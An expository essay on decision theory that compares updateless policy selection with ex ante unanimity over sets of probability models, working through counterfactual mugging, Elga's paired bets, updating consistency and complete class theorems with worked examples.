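# Updateless policy selection and ex ante unanimity over many models: do they share the same commitment problems?

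## What do the two rules say?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and at each choice takes the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

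Two rules depart from that account by having the agent rank whole plans before it observes anything, instead of ranking single acts as the choices come up. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks plans using a single assignment of probabilities. The agent picks the best plan and carries it out, whatever it learns along the way. Ex ante (beforehand) unanimity grew out of work in economics and philosophy on agents who cannot settle on one assignment of probabilities. Such an agent uses several, and ranks one plan above another only if it is better under every one of them.

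### Policies, priors and models

A policy, or plan, is a rule for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. For example, someone who will hear a forecast of either rain or sun, and who can take an umbrella or leave it, has four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only if the forecast is rain, and take it only if the forecast is sun.

A prior consists of the probabilities an agent holds before it makes the observations in question. A model is one probability distribution that the agent regards as plausible. To be of use in ranking policies, a model has to supply a probability for every outcome under every policy, because other people may react to the policy itself. Write $p(o \mid \pi)$ for the probability that model $p$ gives to outcome $o$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $u(o)$ for the value of that outcome. The expected value of the policy under the model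 is then

$$V_p(\pi) = \sum_o p(o \mid \pi)\, u(o).$$

An agent with precise beliefs has one such distribution, its prior, while an agent with imprecise beliefs has a set of them, $P$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a "credal committee", with each distribution representing one member's opinions.

### Updateless policy selection

With one prior $p$, updateless policy selection comes to a single line:

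$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} V_p(\pi), \quad \text{and after observing } x, \text{ do } \pi^*(x).$$

The agent computes the best policy $\pi^*$ once, before any observation. When it observes $x$, it takes the action that $\pi^*$ assigns to $x$. It never recomputes the ranking of policies with revised probabilities.

The idea comes from the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, receives all its memories and sensations as input, and must return an output. For each possible output, it evaluates what would follow everywhere that its code runs or someone predicts its output. It returns the output with the highest expected utility over all of those places, without excluding possibilities that the input has ruled out.

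That original version still picks one output at a time. Suppose an agent will see either a red or a green light and must say "left" or "right", and a perfect predictor will pay it only if its answers to the two lights would differ. "Left" looks as good as "right" when each light is considered separately, so the agent may well say "left" to both and earn nothing. Dai fixed this in a February 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives formulas for both versions. UDT1, the original, chooses the best output for the input it receives. UDT1.1, the repaired version, chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, in a calculation that does not depend on any input, and then returns the output that this mapping assigns to the input it receives. UDT1.1 is the version that matches the formula above.

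*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls any theory that ranks such mappings "policy selection", and explains that the agent is "updateless" because it picks its policy before it updates on what it sees. An updateless agent still responds to evidence, since its policy may prescribe different acts after different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to report the share of red balls among those remaining, which is what an agent that updated by the usual rule would report.

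The two kinds of agent choose differently when payoffs in one situation depend on what the agent would do in another. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with \$100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent must decide whether to hand over its \$100. If it lands tails, a predictor adds \$10,000 to the agent's balance, provided the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying leaves the agent with \$0 or \$10,100, an average of \$5,050, while refusing leaves it with \$100 for certain. The updateless agent therefore pays, even after it has seen the coin land heads and knows it won't get the \$10,000. An agent that updates on heads compares \$0 with \$100 and keeps its money.

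The algorithm in Dai's post needs probabilities for mathematical facts that it has not worked out, and Dai described maximising expected utility with these probabilities as "a temporary placeholder". Updateless theory took its single prior from standard decision theory, and Dai did not argue in that post that an agent must have a single prior.

### Why hold more than one model?

The usual reason is that the evidence often does not single out one probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells a 1982 example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin. In one tennis match, you know that the players are about equally good. In another, you have never heard of either player. If you had to name the chance that the player serving first will win, you would probably say one half for both matches, but only the first answer rests on good information. A set of models can represent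 this difference with a narrow range of probabilities around one half for the first match and a wide range for the second.

Isaac Levi, the philosopher who did most to develop this view from the 1970s on, insisted that the refusal to name a number need not come from a muddled mind. The *Historical appendix* quotes Levi's view that a determinate judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence available. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi distinguished someone who is committed to one probability but cannot say what it is from someone who knows perfectly well that they regard several as permissible. Only the second condition calls for a different rule of choice. (Levi reserved the word "indeterminate" for it; much of the later literature says "imprecise".)

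One objection is that a range needs endpoints, which look as arbitrary as the single number did. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, concedes this and answers that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That seems right, though it makes the set a rough stand-in for the agent's state of mind, and any verdict that depends on the exact edge of the set deserves suspicion.

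### Ex ante unanimity

With a set of models $P$, ex ante unanimity compares policies as follows:

$$\pi \succ \pi' \iff V_p(\pi) > V_p(\pi') \ \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

If the models disagree about which of two policies is better, the policies are incomparable. If $P$ contains only one model, an updateless agent with that model as its prior would rank the policies the same way.

Economists trace the rule to Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where one knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one does not. Bewley started from the standard axioms for expected utility and dropped completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Faro and Lefort's *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes the result as a utility function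 and a set of priors, with one option at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. The formula above is the strict form, which differs from this one only when some model gives both options the same expected utility. Bewley's options are "acts", meaning functions from states of the world to consequences. A policy fixes a consequence for each state, so in ordinary problems ranking policies means ranking acts.

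In *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), Bewley calls a program of action "maximal" if no other program is preferred to it, and shows that an agent may be able to achieve a maximal program without planning in detail for every contingency. In certain circumstances, the agent needs only a finite calculation in each period that ignores distant future states, so it behaves much like someone who looks for a good enough option and stops. An agent can therefore sometimes satisfy ex ante unanimity, which is a standard for judging whole policies, without working out a whole policy in advance.

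Levi accepted sets of probabilities but thought unanimity too lenient as a guide to choice. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays \$55 if a hypothesis is true and loses \$45 if it is false, take a second bet that pays \$55 if the hypothesis is false and loses \$45 if it is true, or abstain, and that every probability for the hypothesis is permissible. Neither bet beats abstaining under all the probabilities, so unanimity permits abstaining. Yet under each probability at least one of the bets has a positive expected value, so abstaining is never the best of the three. Levi ruled it out because he required an admissible option to be best under at least one permissible probability.

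### A permissive version and a default version

The formula for unanimity gives an incomplete ranking, which is not enough on its own to determine a choice. There are two common ways to choose an option from such a ranking.

Under the permissive version, the agent may pick any policy unless another policy beats it in every model. This is Bewley's notion of a maximal program, and Levi names Amartya Sen, Hans Herzberger and Peter Walley as defenders of the same idea for choice in general. If several policies qualify, the agent may choose among them on other grounds or use a fallback rule, such as picking the policy with the best worst case.

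In the default version, the agent keeps to a default policy, or status quo, unless a change does better under every model. Bewley called this inertia. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who might reasonably want good grounds before switching from an established treatment to a new one. Inertia does not follow from the unanimity ranking, and Bewley's abstract introduces it as an added assumption. In the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the central problem is to make the assumption precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley offers three formulations. This is difficult because nothing in a set of models identifies one policy as the status quo, so the default has to come from somewhere else, such as habit, law or what the agent was already doing.

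### Three policies and two models

To see how all of these agents behave, suppose there are two models and three policies, A, B and C, with the expected values below. An updateless agent needs a single prior, which it can form by giving Model 1 a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and Model 2 a weight $1-w$.

| Policy | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 | Value with weight $w$ on Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
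| A | 4 | 1 | $1 + 3w$ |
| B | 3 | 3 | $3$ |
| C | 1 | 2 | $2 - w$ |

Policy B beats C in both models, so unanimity ranks B above C. A beats B in Model 1 but loses to it in Model 2, so the two are incomparable. A and C are also incomparable.

The updateless agent never picks C, because C is worth at most 2 and B is always worth 3. A is worth $1 + 3w$, so the agent picks A if $w$ is above 2/3, picks B if $w$ is below 2/3, and is indifferent at exactly 2/3. An agent that sets $w$ at 0.66 will therefore commit to a different policy from one that sets it at 0.67. If the evidence does not favor one weight over the other, the choice depends on a number that the agent more or less made up.

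The permissive agent may pick A or B but not C. It can rule out C without assigning weights to the models, but it needs something more to choose between A and B. The default agent stays with its default if that is A or B. If its default is C, it moves to B, the only policy that both models prefer to C. It may not move from C to A, although the permissive agent may pick A.

A and B are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for A would make A better. But if A's values rise to 4.1 and 1.1, the models still disagree in the same way. Incomparability is also not transitive. When offered only two options, the permissive agent may take C over A and A over B, but it must take B over C.

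So far the unanimity test has been used to compare policies in advance. An agent could instead use step-level unanimity, which applies the test to single acts at each choice, after updating every model on what the agent has observed. An agent that wants to hold to its earlier comparison of policies needs a further principle, such as resolute choice (carrying out a plan adopted earlier even when one would now prefer to deviate) or Dynamic Strong Maximality, which permits a plan only if it is undominated now and was not beaten earlier by another plan that is also undominated now. The updateless rule already includes sticking to the policy.

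Both rules might commit the agent too early, because it fixes its response to decisive information using beliefs it formed without that information. They might also lead it to yield to first committers, opponents who bind themselves to a demand before the agent has chosen and so leave it to adapt.

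## Why judge a whole policy in advance?

Ranking whole policies in advance helps an agent only if deciding one step at a time would lead it to act differently. Often the actions would be the same, so the case for either rule rests on problems in which they differ. For updateless theorists, the standard problem is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent with a single prior does badly by reconsidering. For agents with many models, it is a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, which such an agent may decline one after the other and so miss a sure gain. An agent that judges whole policies does better in both problems, but the problems have different causes, and a solution to one may not solve the other.

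### Counterfactual mugging with one prior

Nesov (2009) posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* a few months before Dai's post, with heads and tails swapped. Omega, an honest predictor, tells you that its fair coin landed tails and asks you for \$100. The \$10,000 would have come on heads. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing by paying now.

Nesov then asks how the offer looks from before the toss. Let $h$ be the prior probability of heads, the winning side, and count each payoff as a change from what you have now. Refusing is worth 0 whichever way the coin lands. The policy of paying is worth

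$$V_h(\text{pay}) = 10{,}000\,h - 100\,(1-h) = 10{,}100\,h - 100.$$

With a fair coin, this comes to \$4,950. The policy of paying beats refusing whenever $h$ exceeds 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Even someone who gave heads a 1% chance would expect to gain \$1 on average from paying.

Once you have seen tails, your probability for heads is 0, and the same formula gives −\$100. An agent that updates therefore refuses to pay, although just before the toss it would have ranked paying higher. Its values haven't changed, and it has made no mistake about the coin. Omega asks for nothing on heads, so whether you get the \$10,000 depends on what you would do on tails. An agent that updates on tails drops the heads branch from its calculation, and with it the whole benefit of paying.

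The predictor doesn't have to be good. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability $q$, whichever policy you have. Paying then beats refusing in advance by

$$10{,}000\,h\,(2q-1) - 100\,(1-h),$$

which for a fair coin is positive as soon as $q$ exceeds 0.505. If the predictor merely guesses ($q = 0.5$), the policy of paying loses \$50 on average, and there is no longer any conflict between the judgement before the toss and the judgement after it. Modest predictors of this kind are common. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the examples of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle will drive and of users who adapt to a recommendation system.

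Nesov points out that if you had known about the deal beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit \$1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay. Refusing would then cost more than paying, so even an agent that updates would pay. But in Nesov's story you hear of the deal only after the toss, which leaves open whether you still have a reason to pay.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) distinguishes four possible reasons to act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. You might have made an earlier general commitment to act as you would have wished to bind yourself. You might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because you think that world exists. You might suspect that you are a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, and that paying will earn the real you \$10,000. Or you might reject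 the theories on which you should refuse and adopt UDT outright. The simulation reason departs somewhat from the terms of the story, because Omega is honest and has told you that the coin really landed tails. The commitment reason is the least contentious but also the narrowest, because it doesn't apply to someone who had made no such commitment when Omega turned up.

The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* builds on that narrow answer. It advises committing now, once and for all, to whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and it treats the study of such commitments as separate from the question of which act is rational. This approach rightly counts the \$100 as a plain loss to someone who has already seen the coin land tails. It also explains why one would want to rank policies early. An agent with many models can use the same argument, so long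 as making the commitment is the better choice under every model.

### The same toss with many models

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a reply to Nesov, raises the question of where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation come from. Omega said the coin was fair, but Nesov adds in a postscript that it is deterministic, so it would land the same way in nearly every world. The one half therefore describes what you did not know before the toss. An agent might reasonably be unable to assign a single probability to that, especially if it knows less about the coin than Nesov's reader does.

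Suppose the agent holds a set of models in which $h$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and Omega is always a perfect predictor. The last three rows of the table cover this set, and the first row shows a more sceptical model.

| Probability of heads ($h$) | Value of paying, before the toss | Value of paying, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −\$49.50 | −\$100 |
| 0.3 | \$2,930 | −\$100 |
| 0.5 | \$4,950 | −\$100 |
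| 0.7 | \$6,970 | −\$100 |

Refusing is always worth 0. Before the toss, the policy of paying has a higher value under every model from 0.3 to 0.7, so ex ante unanimity ranks it first. After tails, the probability of heads is 0 under every updated model, so refusing has the higher value. Of the two rules, then, only ex ante unanimity is updateless in this case. An agent that ranks policies by ex ante unanimity and carries out the top one will hand over its \$100, as Dai's agent does. An agent that uses step-level unanimity will wait, apply the rule to its updated models, and keep the money.

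Adding the sceptical model with $h = 0.005$ to the set breaks unanimity in advance and makes paying and refusing incomparable, however many other models give paying the higher expected value. An updateless agent averages over the models, so the same doubt need not change its choice. Suppose its prior puts 99 per cent of the weight on the sceptical model and 1 per cent on the fair coin. The policy of paying is then worth $0.99 \times (-49.5) + 0.01 \times 4{,}950$, or about 50 cents, so the agent still pays. An updateless agent can therefore give nearly all the weight to a model in which paying has a negative expected value and still pay, provided the stakes in the other model are high enough.

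The models can also differ on which agent one is likely to meet. One of Nesov's readers invented "No-mega", who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let $n$ be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, and let the coin be fair. In advance, a policy of paying is worth $4{,}950\,(1-n)$ and one of refusing is worth $10{,}000\,n$, so paying is better only if $n$ is below about 0.33. A model with $n = 0.4$ would break unanimity even if all the models gave the coin the same odds.

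An agent that is supposed to rank its policies without updating on observations can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega has appeared, because Omega's appearance is an observation. Someone who judges policies in advance has to say how far in advance. If an agent with many models judges from an earlier point, it will probably have a wider set of models, because it has less evidence with which to exclude any of them, and a wider set makes unanimity harder to reach.

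### Elga's two bets

Agents with many models face the problem even without a predictor. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) grants that a range of probabilities is a very natural response to limited evidence, but argues that no perfectly rational agent could hold one.

Let $H$ be any proposition for which the agent's models give probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers the agent two bets in quick succession:

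- Bet A loses \$10 if $H$ is true and wins \$15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 otherwise.

The agent knows from the start that it will receive both offers, and it learns nothing about $H$ between them. It cares only about money and values each dollar equally.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) works out what an agent with one probability $x$ for $H$ would do. Bet A is worth $15 - 25x$, so the agent should take it if $x$ is below 3/5. Bet B is worth $25x - 10$, so the agent should take it if $x$ is above 2/5. Every value of $x$ is below 3/5 or above 2/5, so an agent with one prior always accepts at least one bet.

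With the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, the models disagree about each bet on its own. Bet A is worth \$12.50 at 0.1 and −\$5 at 0.8, while Bet B is worth −\$7.50 at 0.1 and \$10 at 0.8. An agent that applies the permissive version to single acts may therefore refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed it \$5. Elga takes it as obvious that a rational agent would not do this, and Mahtani calls it "a stupid thing to do".

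The mistake shows up clearly when the agent compares whole plans.

| Plan | Value if $H$ has probability 0.1 | Value if $H$ has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | \$5 | \$5 |
| Accept A only | \$12.50 | −\$5 |
| Accept B only | −\$7.50 | \$10 |
| Refuse both | \$0 | \$0 |

Accepting both beats refusing both in every model, so ex ante unanimity excludes refusing both. It leaves the other three plans incomparable, which seems right for someone who knows so little about $H$. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, points out that permission to do each of two things does not imply permission to do both.

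The default version does worse still if the agent applies it one bet at a time. If its default is to decline, it must decline both A and B, because the models disagree about each. It is then certain to miss out on the \$5, whereas the permissive agent only risked missing out. If it instead applied the default version to whole plans, starting from "refuse both", it would move to "accept both", the only plan that every model prefers to refusing both.

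Elga concluded that rational agents have exact probabilities. Elga considered letting the agent rely on a plan but rejected this, arguing that someone who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against Bet B whether or not they turned down Bet A. Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, and saw no duty to judge the two offers by the same probability. Elga admitted having no further argument against someone who holds this view.

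The set of models may not be to blame, though. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that an agent with the same set of models avoids the loss if it looks ahead and always maximises its worst-case expected value. Mahtani explains why. If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, because accepting guarantees it \$5 while refusing has a worst-case expected value of −\$5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because accepting has a worst-case expected value of −\$7.50. The agent can foresee this when it is offered A, so it is in effect choosing between \$5 and nothing, and it takes both bets.

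A permissive agent can't reason this way, because its rule doesn't settle what it will do next. After accepting Bet A, it may accept Bet B, or it may refuse B because one model gives $H$ a low probability. So when it considers A, it can't tell which plan it is starting. The loss arises because the agent may act on any model it likes at each step and doesn't have to use the same one each time.

Sud suggests that such an agent should choose a first act that leads to an acceptable plan whatever it does afterwards. Accepting A passes this test, since "accept both" and "accept A only" are both acceptable. Refusing A fails, because the agent might then refuse B too. The agent only has to judge whole plans from its current position, and never has to consult its past choices. Sud also constructs a more elaborate series of bets that this rule handles badly, so the rule works in a limited range of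 cases. But it shows that an agent can have reason to compare whole plans without having reason to feel bound by an old one.

### Each model agrees with its own update

Elga's agent learns nothing between its choices. When an agent does observe an event, each of its models changes. But as long as nobody predicts or otherwise reacts to the agent's policy, updating cannot reverse a unanimous preference between policies that differ only in what they prescribe if that event occurs.

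To make this exact, let $f$ and $g$ be two policies that lead to the same consequences in every state outside some event $E$. Write $f(s)$ for the consequence of $f$ in state $s$, and suppose that each model $p$ gives $E$ a positive probability that does not depend on the policy. The value of $f$ after $p$ updates on $E$ is

$$V_p(f \mid E) = \sum_{s \in E} \frac{p(s)}{p(E)}\, u(f(s)).$$

Outside $E$ the two policies have the same payoffs, so those terms cancel when one subtracts the value of $g$ from the value of $f$:

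$$V_p(f) - V_p(g) = \sum_{s \in E} p(s)\,\big[u(f(s)) - u(g(s))\big] = p(E)\,\big[V_p(f \mid E) - V_p(g \mid E)\big].$$

Because $p(E)$ is positive, the difference in advance and the difference after updating have the same sign. So $f$ is better than $g$ in every model in advance if and only if it is better in every updated model. Faro and Lefort prove the "at least as good" version similarly, by dividing by $p(E)$. They credit Bewley in 1987 and Epstein and Le Breton in 1993 with earlier discussions of the equivalence as a kind of "folk theorem", a result known in a field before anyone is sure who proved it.

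For example, suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and going without one is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. One policy is to take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain, and the other is never to take it. In one model, the probability of a rainy forecast is 0.2 and the probability of rain after such a forecast is 0.9. In another model, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. After a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella is better by 5 in the first model and by 1 in the second. The policies differ only after a rainy forecast, so in advance the first policy is better by $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, respectively. The size of the advantage differs between the models, but in both of them the first policy is better before the forecast and after a rainy one.

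Suppose that, in advance, no other plan beats the agent's plan in every model. After the agent observes $E$, another way of proceeding may do better than the plan in some of the updated models, but never in all of them. If one did better in all of them, the agent could have written it into the plan for the case of $E$ and left the rest alone. By the equation above, the altered plan would then have beaten the original in every model from the start.

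With one prior, this means the best policy remains best after every observation that had positive probability. An updating agent then does as well as an updateless one, so judging policies in advance is optional.

### What goes wrong in each case

Counterfactual mugging escapes this result because its two policies do not differ only on tails. They prescribe different *acts* only on tails, but their payoffs differ on heads as well:

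$$V_h(\text{pay}) - V_h(\text{refuse}) = \underbrace{10{,}000\,h}_{\text{heads}} + \underbrace{(1-h)(-100)}_{\text{tails}}.$$

The proof requires the heads term to be zero, but Omega's prediction makes it large. If Omega gave everyone \$10,000 on heads, regardless of what they would have done on tails, the heads term would vanish. Refusing would then be better both before the toss, by $100\,(1-h)$, and after tails, by \$100, so there would be no conflict. Using a single model instead of a set would not remove the conflict, because the reversal can occur with just one model.

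Unlike counterfactual mugging, Elga's bets involve no predictor, and the problem disappears with a single model. No model's ranking of the plans ever changes. Every model ranks "accept both" above "refuse both" in advance, but once the agent has refused A, it can no longer accept both. It can only accept B or refuse both, and the models disagreed about that pair from the start. An agent that ends up refusing both went wrong when it refused A, because that ruled out the only plan every model ranked above refusing both. In counterfactual mugging, both acts are still available after tails, but every model's ranking of them has reversed.

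Aryal and colleagues also treat these as separate difficulties, though their agent maximises its worst case instead of requiring unanimity. In one test, the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and its worst-case regret (shortfall from the best achievable reward) is lower than that of ordinary learning agents. Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts \$1 million in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing \$1,000, untouched. The agent takes only the opaque box, which is the more profitable policy.

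When an observation rules out a branch, ordinary updating discards the expected payoff from that branch, but one step in their updating rule adds it to a running total. In Nesov's case, this step still credits the policy of paying with $10{,}000\,h$ after the coin has landed tails, so paying is still worth $10{,}100\,h - 100$, as it was before the toss. This illustration depends on comparing paying with refusing before the full rule rescales the result, because with a single model the full rule reduces to ordinary updating. The step would not help a permissive agent facing Elga's bets, since no observation rules out any branch there.

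Step-by-step choice can also fail with one prior and no predictor, if the agent has infinitely many choices to make. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. Updateless policy selection as it stands does not solve this problem, because there is no best policy to select. Accepting only the first $n$ pieces is worth $1 - 1/2^n$, which keeps rising with $n$.

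A finite problem can include both a predictor and a free choice among incomparable acts. In the coin toss, with the sceptical model of $h = 0.005$ in the set, the models rank the two policies differently before the toss, so a permissive agent may adopt either. If it adopts the policy of paying and the coin lands tails, refusing is better on every updated model. Without a predictor, no plan that was permissible in advance could turn out worse than an alternative on every updated model.

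## Could an updateless agent have chosen every policy that unanimity permits?

A permissive agent has several models and may adopt any policy that no other policy beats in all of them. An updateless agent could form its single prior by averaging those models. If there are finitely many models, and the agents may choose between policies at random without being punished for it, every policy open to the permissive agent is best under some such average. Nobody could then tell from a choice of policy alone which agent made it. If the agents can't randomise, unanimity permits some policies that are not best under any average of the models.

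### Drawing the separating line

Suppose there are $k$ models, and write $V_i(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under model $i$. An average of the models gives each model $i$ a weight $w_i$, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. An updateless agent with this average as its prior values a policy at

$$V_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_i(\pi).$$

An agent randomises by using a chance device to pick a policy before it observes anything, and then carrying out that policy. If it picks $\pi$ with probability $t$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, its randomised policy is worth $t\,V_i(\pi) + (1-t)\,V_i(\pi')$ under model $i$.

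The theorem is that no policy beats $\pi^*$ in every model if and only if there are weights under which $\pi^*$ has the highest average value. The "if" direction is immediate, because a policy that beat $\pi^*$ in every model would also have a higher average than $\pi^*$ under any weights.

The other direction is easiest to see with two models. We can plot each policy as a point, with its value under Model 1 on the horizontal axis and its value under Model 2 on the vertical axis. Suppose that no policy beats $\pi^*$ in both models.

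1. Let $S$ be the set of all points that the agent can reach, including those it reaches by randomising. If $S$ contains two points, it contains the whole straight segment between them, because the agent can mix the two policies in any proportion. A set with this property is convex.
2. Let $Q$ be the region strictly above and to the right of $\pi^*$. Any policy in $Q$ would beat $\pi^*$ in both models, so $S$ and $Q$ have no point in common. $Q$ is convex too.
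3. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Write this line as $w_1 x + w_2 y = c$, with $w_1 x + w_2 y \le c$ on the side of $S$ and $w_1 x + w_2 y \ge c$ on the side of $Q$.
4. Neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ is negative. $Q$ stretches without limit to the right and upwards, so with a negative $w_1$, for example, points far enough to the right would fall below $c$. The two numbers aren't both zero either, so dividing the equation by their sum turns them into weights that sum to 1.
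5. The point for $\pi^*$ lies in $S$, so its weighted value is at most $c$. It is also the corner of $Q$, with points of $Q$ as close to it as one likes, so its weighted value is at least $c$. It is therefore exactly $c$, and nothing in $S$ exceeds $c$. Hence $\pi^*$ is best under these weights.

The same steps work with more models, except that the line becomes a plane with three models and a hyperplane with more than three. In the first section's example, policies A and B were worth (4, 1) and (3, 3). The line $2x + y = 9$ passes through both and corresponds to a weight of 2/3 on Model 1, where the updateless agent switched from one policy to the other. For every weight below 2/3, there is another line that touches the set only at B. Someone who sees an agent choose B therefore learns very little about its prior, or about whether it has one.

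Statisticians call this result a complete class theorem. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a similar proof for finitely many states of the world and credit the general theory to Abraham Wald and David Blackwell. Their coordinates are a rule's expected losses in each possible state, while ours are a policy's values under each model. The proof doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent, so it applies here too. The essay *Complete Class* replaces states with people. Each weight is then a person's share in a joint decision, and the theorem becomes an argument for maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility.

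Polson and Zantedeschi use a stricter standard than ex ante unanimity. They reject a rule if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose one policy is worth 4 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, while a second is worth 4 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2. Unanimity permits the first policy because the second is no better in Model 1, and an updateless agent that put all its weight on Model 1 would be indifferent between them. The stricter standard rules out the first policy. Polson and Zantedeschi show that an agent can't be indifferent between two such policies if it gives every state a positive weight.

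An agent that carries out one of these policies may seem to be learning which model to trust. If nobody predicts or reacts to its policy, then after observing $x$ it acts like an agent that has used Bayes' rule to change each weight from $w_i$ to something proportional to $w_i\,p_i(x)$. For example, the two weather models from the last section gave a rainy forecast probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. After such a forecast, a policy that is best under equal weights prescribes whatever is best under weights of 1/4 and 3/4. *Complete Class* reports a similar result by Andrew Critch, that if a group of people with different beliefs has an efficient policy, those whose predictions come true gain influence over the group's later decisions. A permissive agent can behave this way without ever assigning weights.

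### Why randomising matters

Suppose the agent has only three policies, D, E and F.

| Policy | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 | Value with weight $w$ on Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | $4w$ |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | $1.5$ |
| F | 0 | 4 | $4 - 4w$ |

Neither D nor F beats E in both models, so unanimity permits all three. But no updateless agent that averages these models would choose E, because D is worth at least 2 if $w$ is at least 1/2, and F is worth at least 2 if $w$ is at most 1/2.

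If the agent tosses a fair coin between D and F, the mixture is worth 2 under either model, so it beats E under both. So does any mixture that picks D with a probability between 3/8 and 5/8. On the graph, E lies below the segment from D to F. Any line through E with nonnegative weights leaves D or F on its upper side, so E is never best. Randomising adds the segment to the set, and part of the segment lies above and to the right of E.

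The difference between permitting E and selecting it is also the difference between the permissive version, which this literature calls maximality, and Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best under at least one permissible probability. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules for a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and maximality permits it but Levi's rule does not. An agent that randomises can do slightly better by choosing, with probability 0.8, an option that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and otherwise one that pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails. This mixture has an expected value of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Troffaes concludes that perhaps one should not count the sure 2.35 as optimal.

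In general, the two rules permit the same options if the set of options is convex and the set of probabilities is convex and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Peter Walley proved this result in the theory of imprecise probabilities, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) prove it again in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The averages of finitely many models always form a closed set, so the theorem above needs no extra condition.

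With infinitely many models, it can matter whether the set includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states in which the first two have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. One option is worth 0.2 for certain, another is worth $p_1$, and a third is worth $0.2 + p_2 - 2p_1$. Their set of probabilities comes arbitrarily close to $p_1 = 0.2$, $p_2 = 0.4$, where all three options are worth 0.2, but leaves that point out. The third option isn't best under any probability in the set, yet no mixture of the other two beats it under all of them. If the missing point is added, the third option ties for best there. It would be odd if this one point made a practical difference, given how roughly a set of models represents an agent's state of mind. More generally, according to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), when the set of possibilities isn't compact (roughly,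 closed and bounded), some undominated rules may only be limits of rules that are best under a prior.

Randomising also requires the agent to abide by the result. If the coin picks D, the agent holds a policy worth (4, 0), which is incomparable with E at (1.5, 1.5), so a permissive agent that compares the policies again may switch to E. An agent that always switched to E would never get the (2, 2) that made the coin toss attractive.

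### When a predictor punishes randomising

Step 1 of the proof assumed that a mixture of two policies is worth the average of its parts. This is harmless in most statistical problems, where the world doesn't respond to how the agent decides. Troffaes starts by assuming that the uncertain outcome is independent of the decision. Predictors violate that assumption, but the theorem can still hold.

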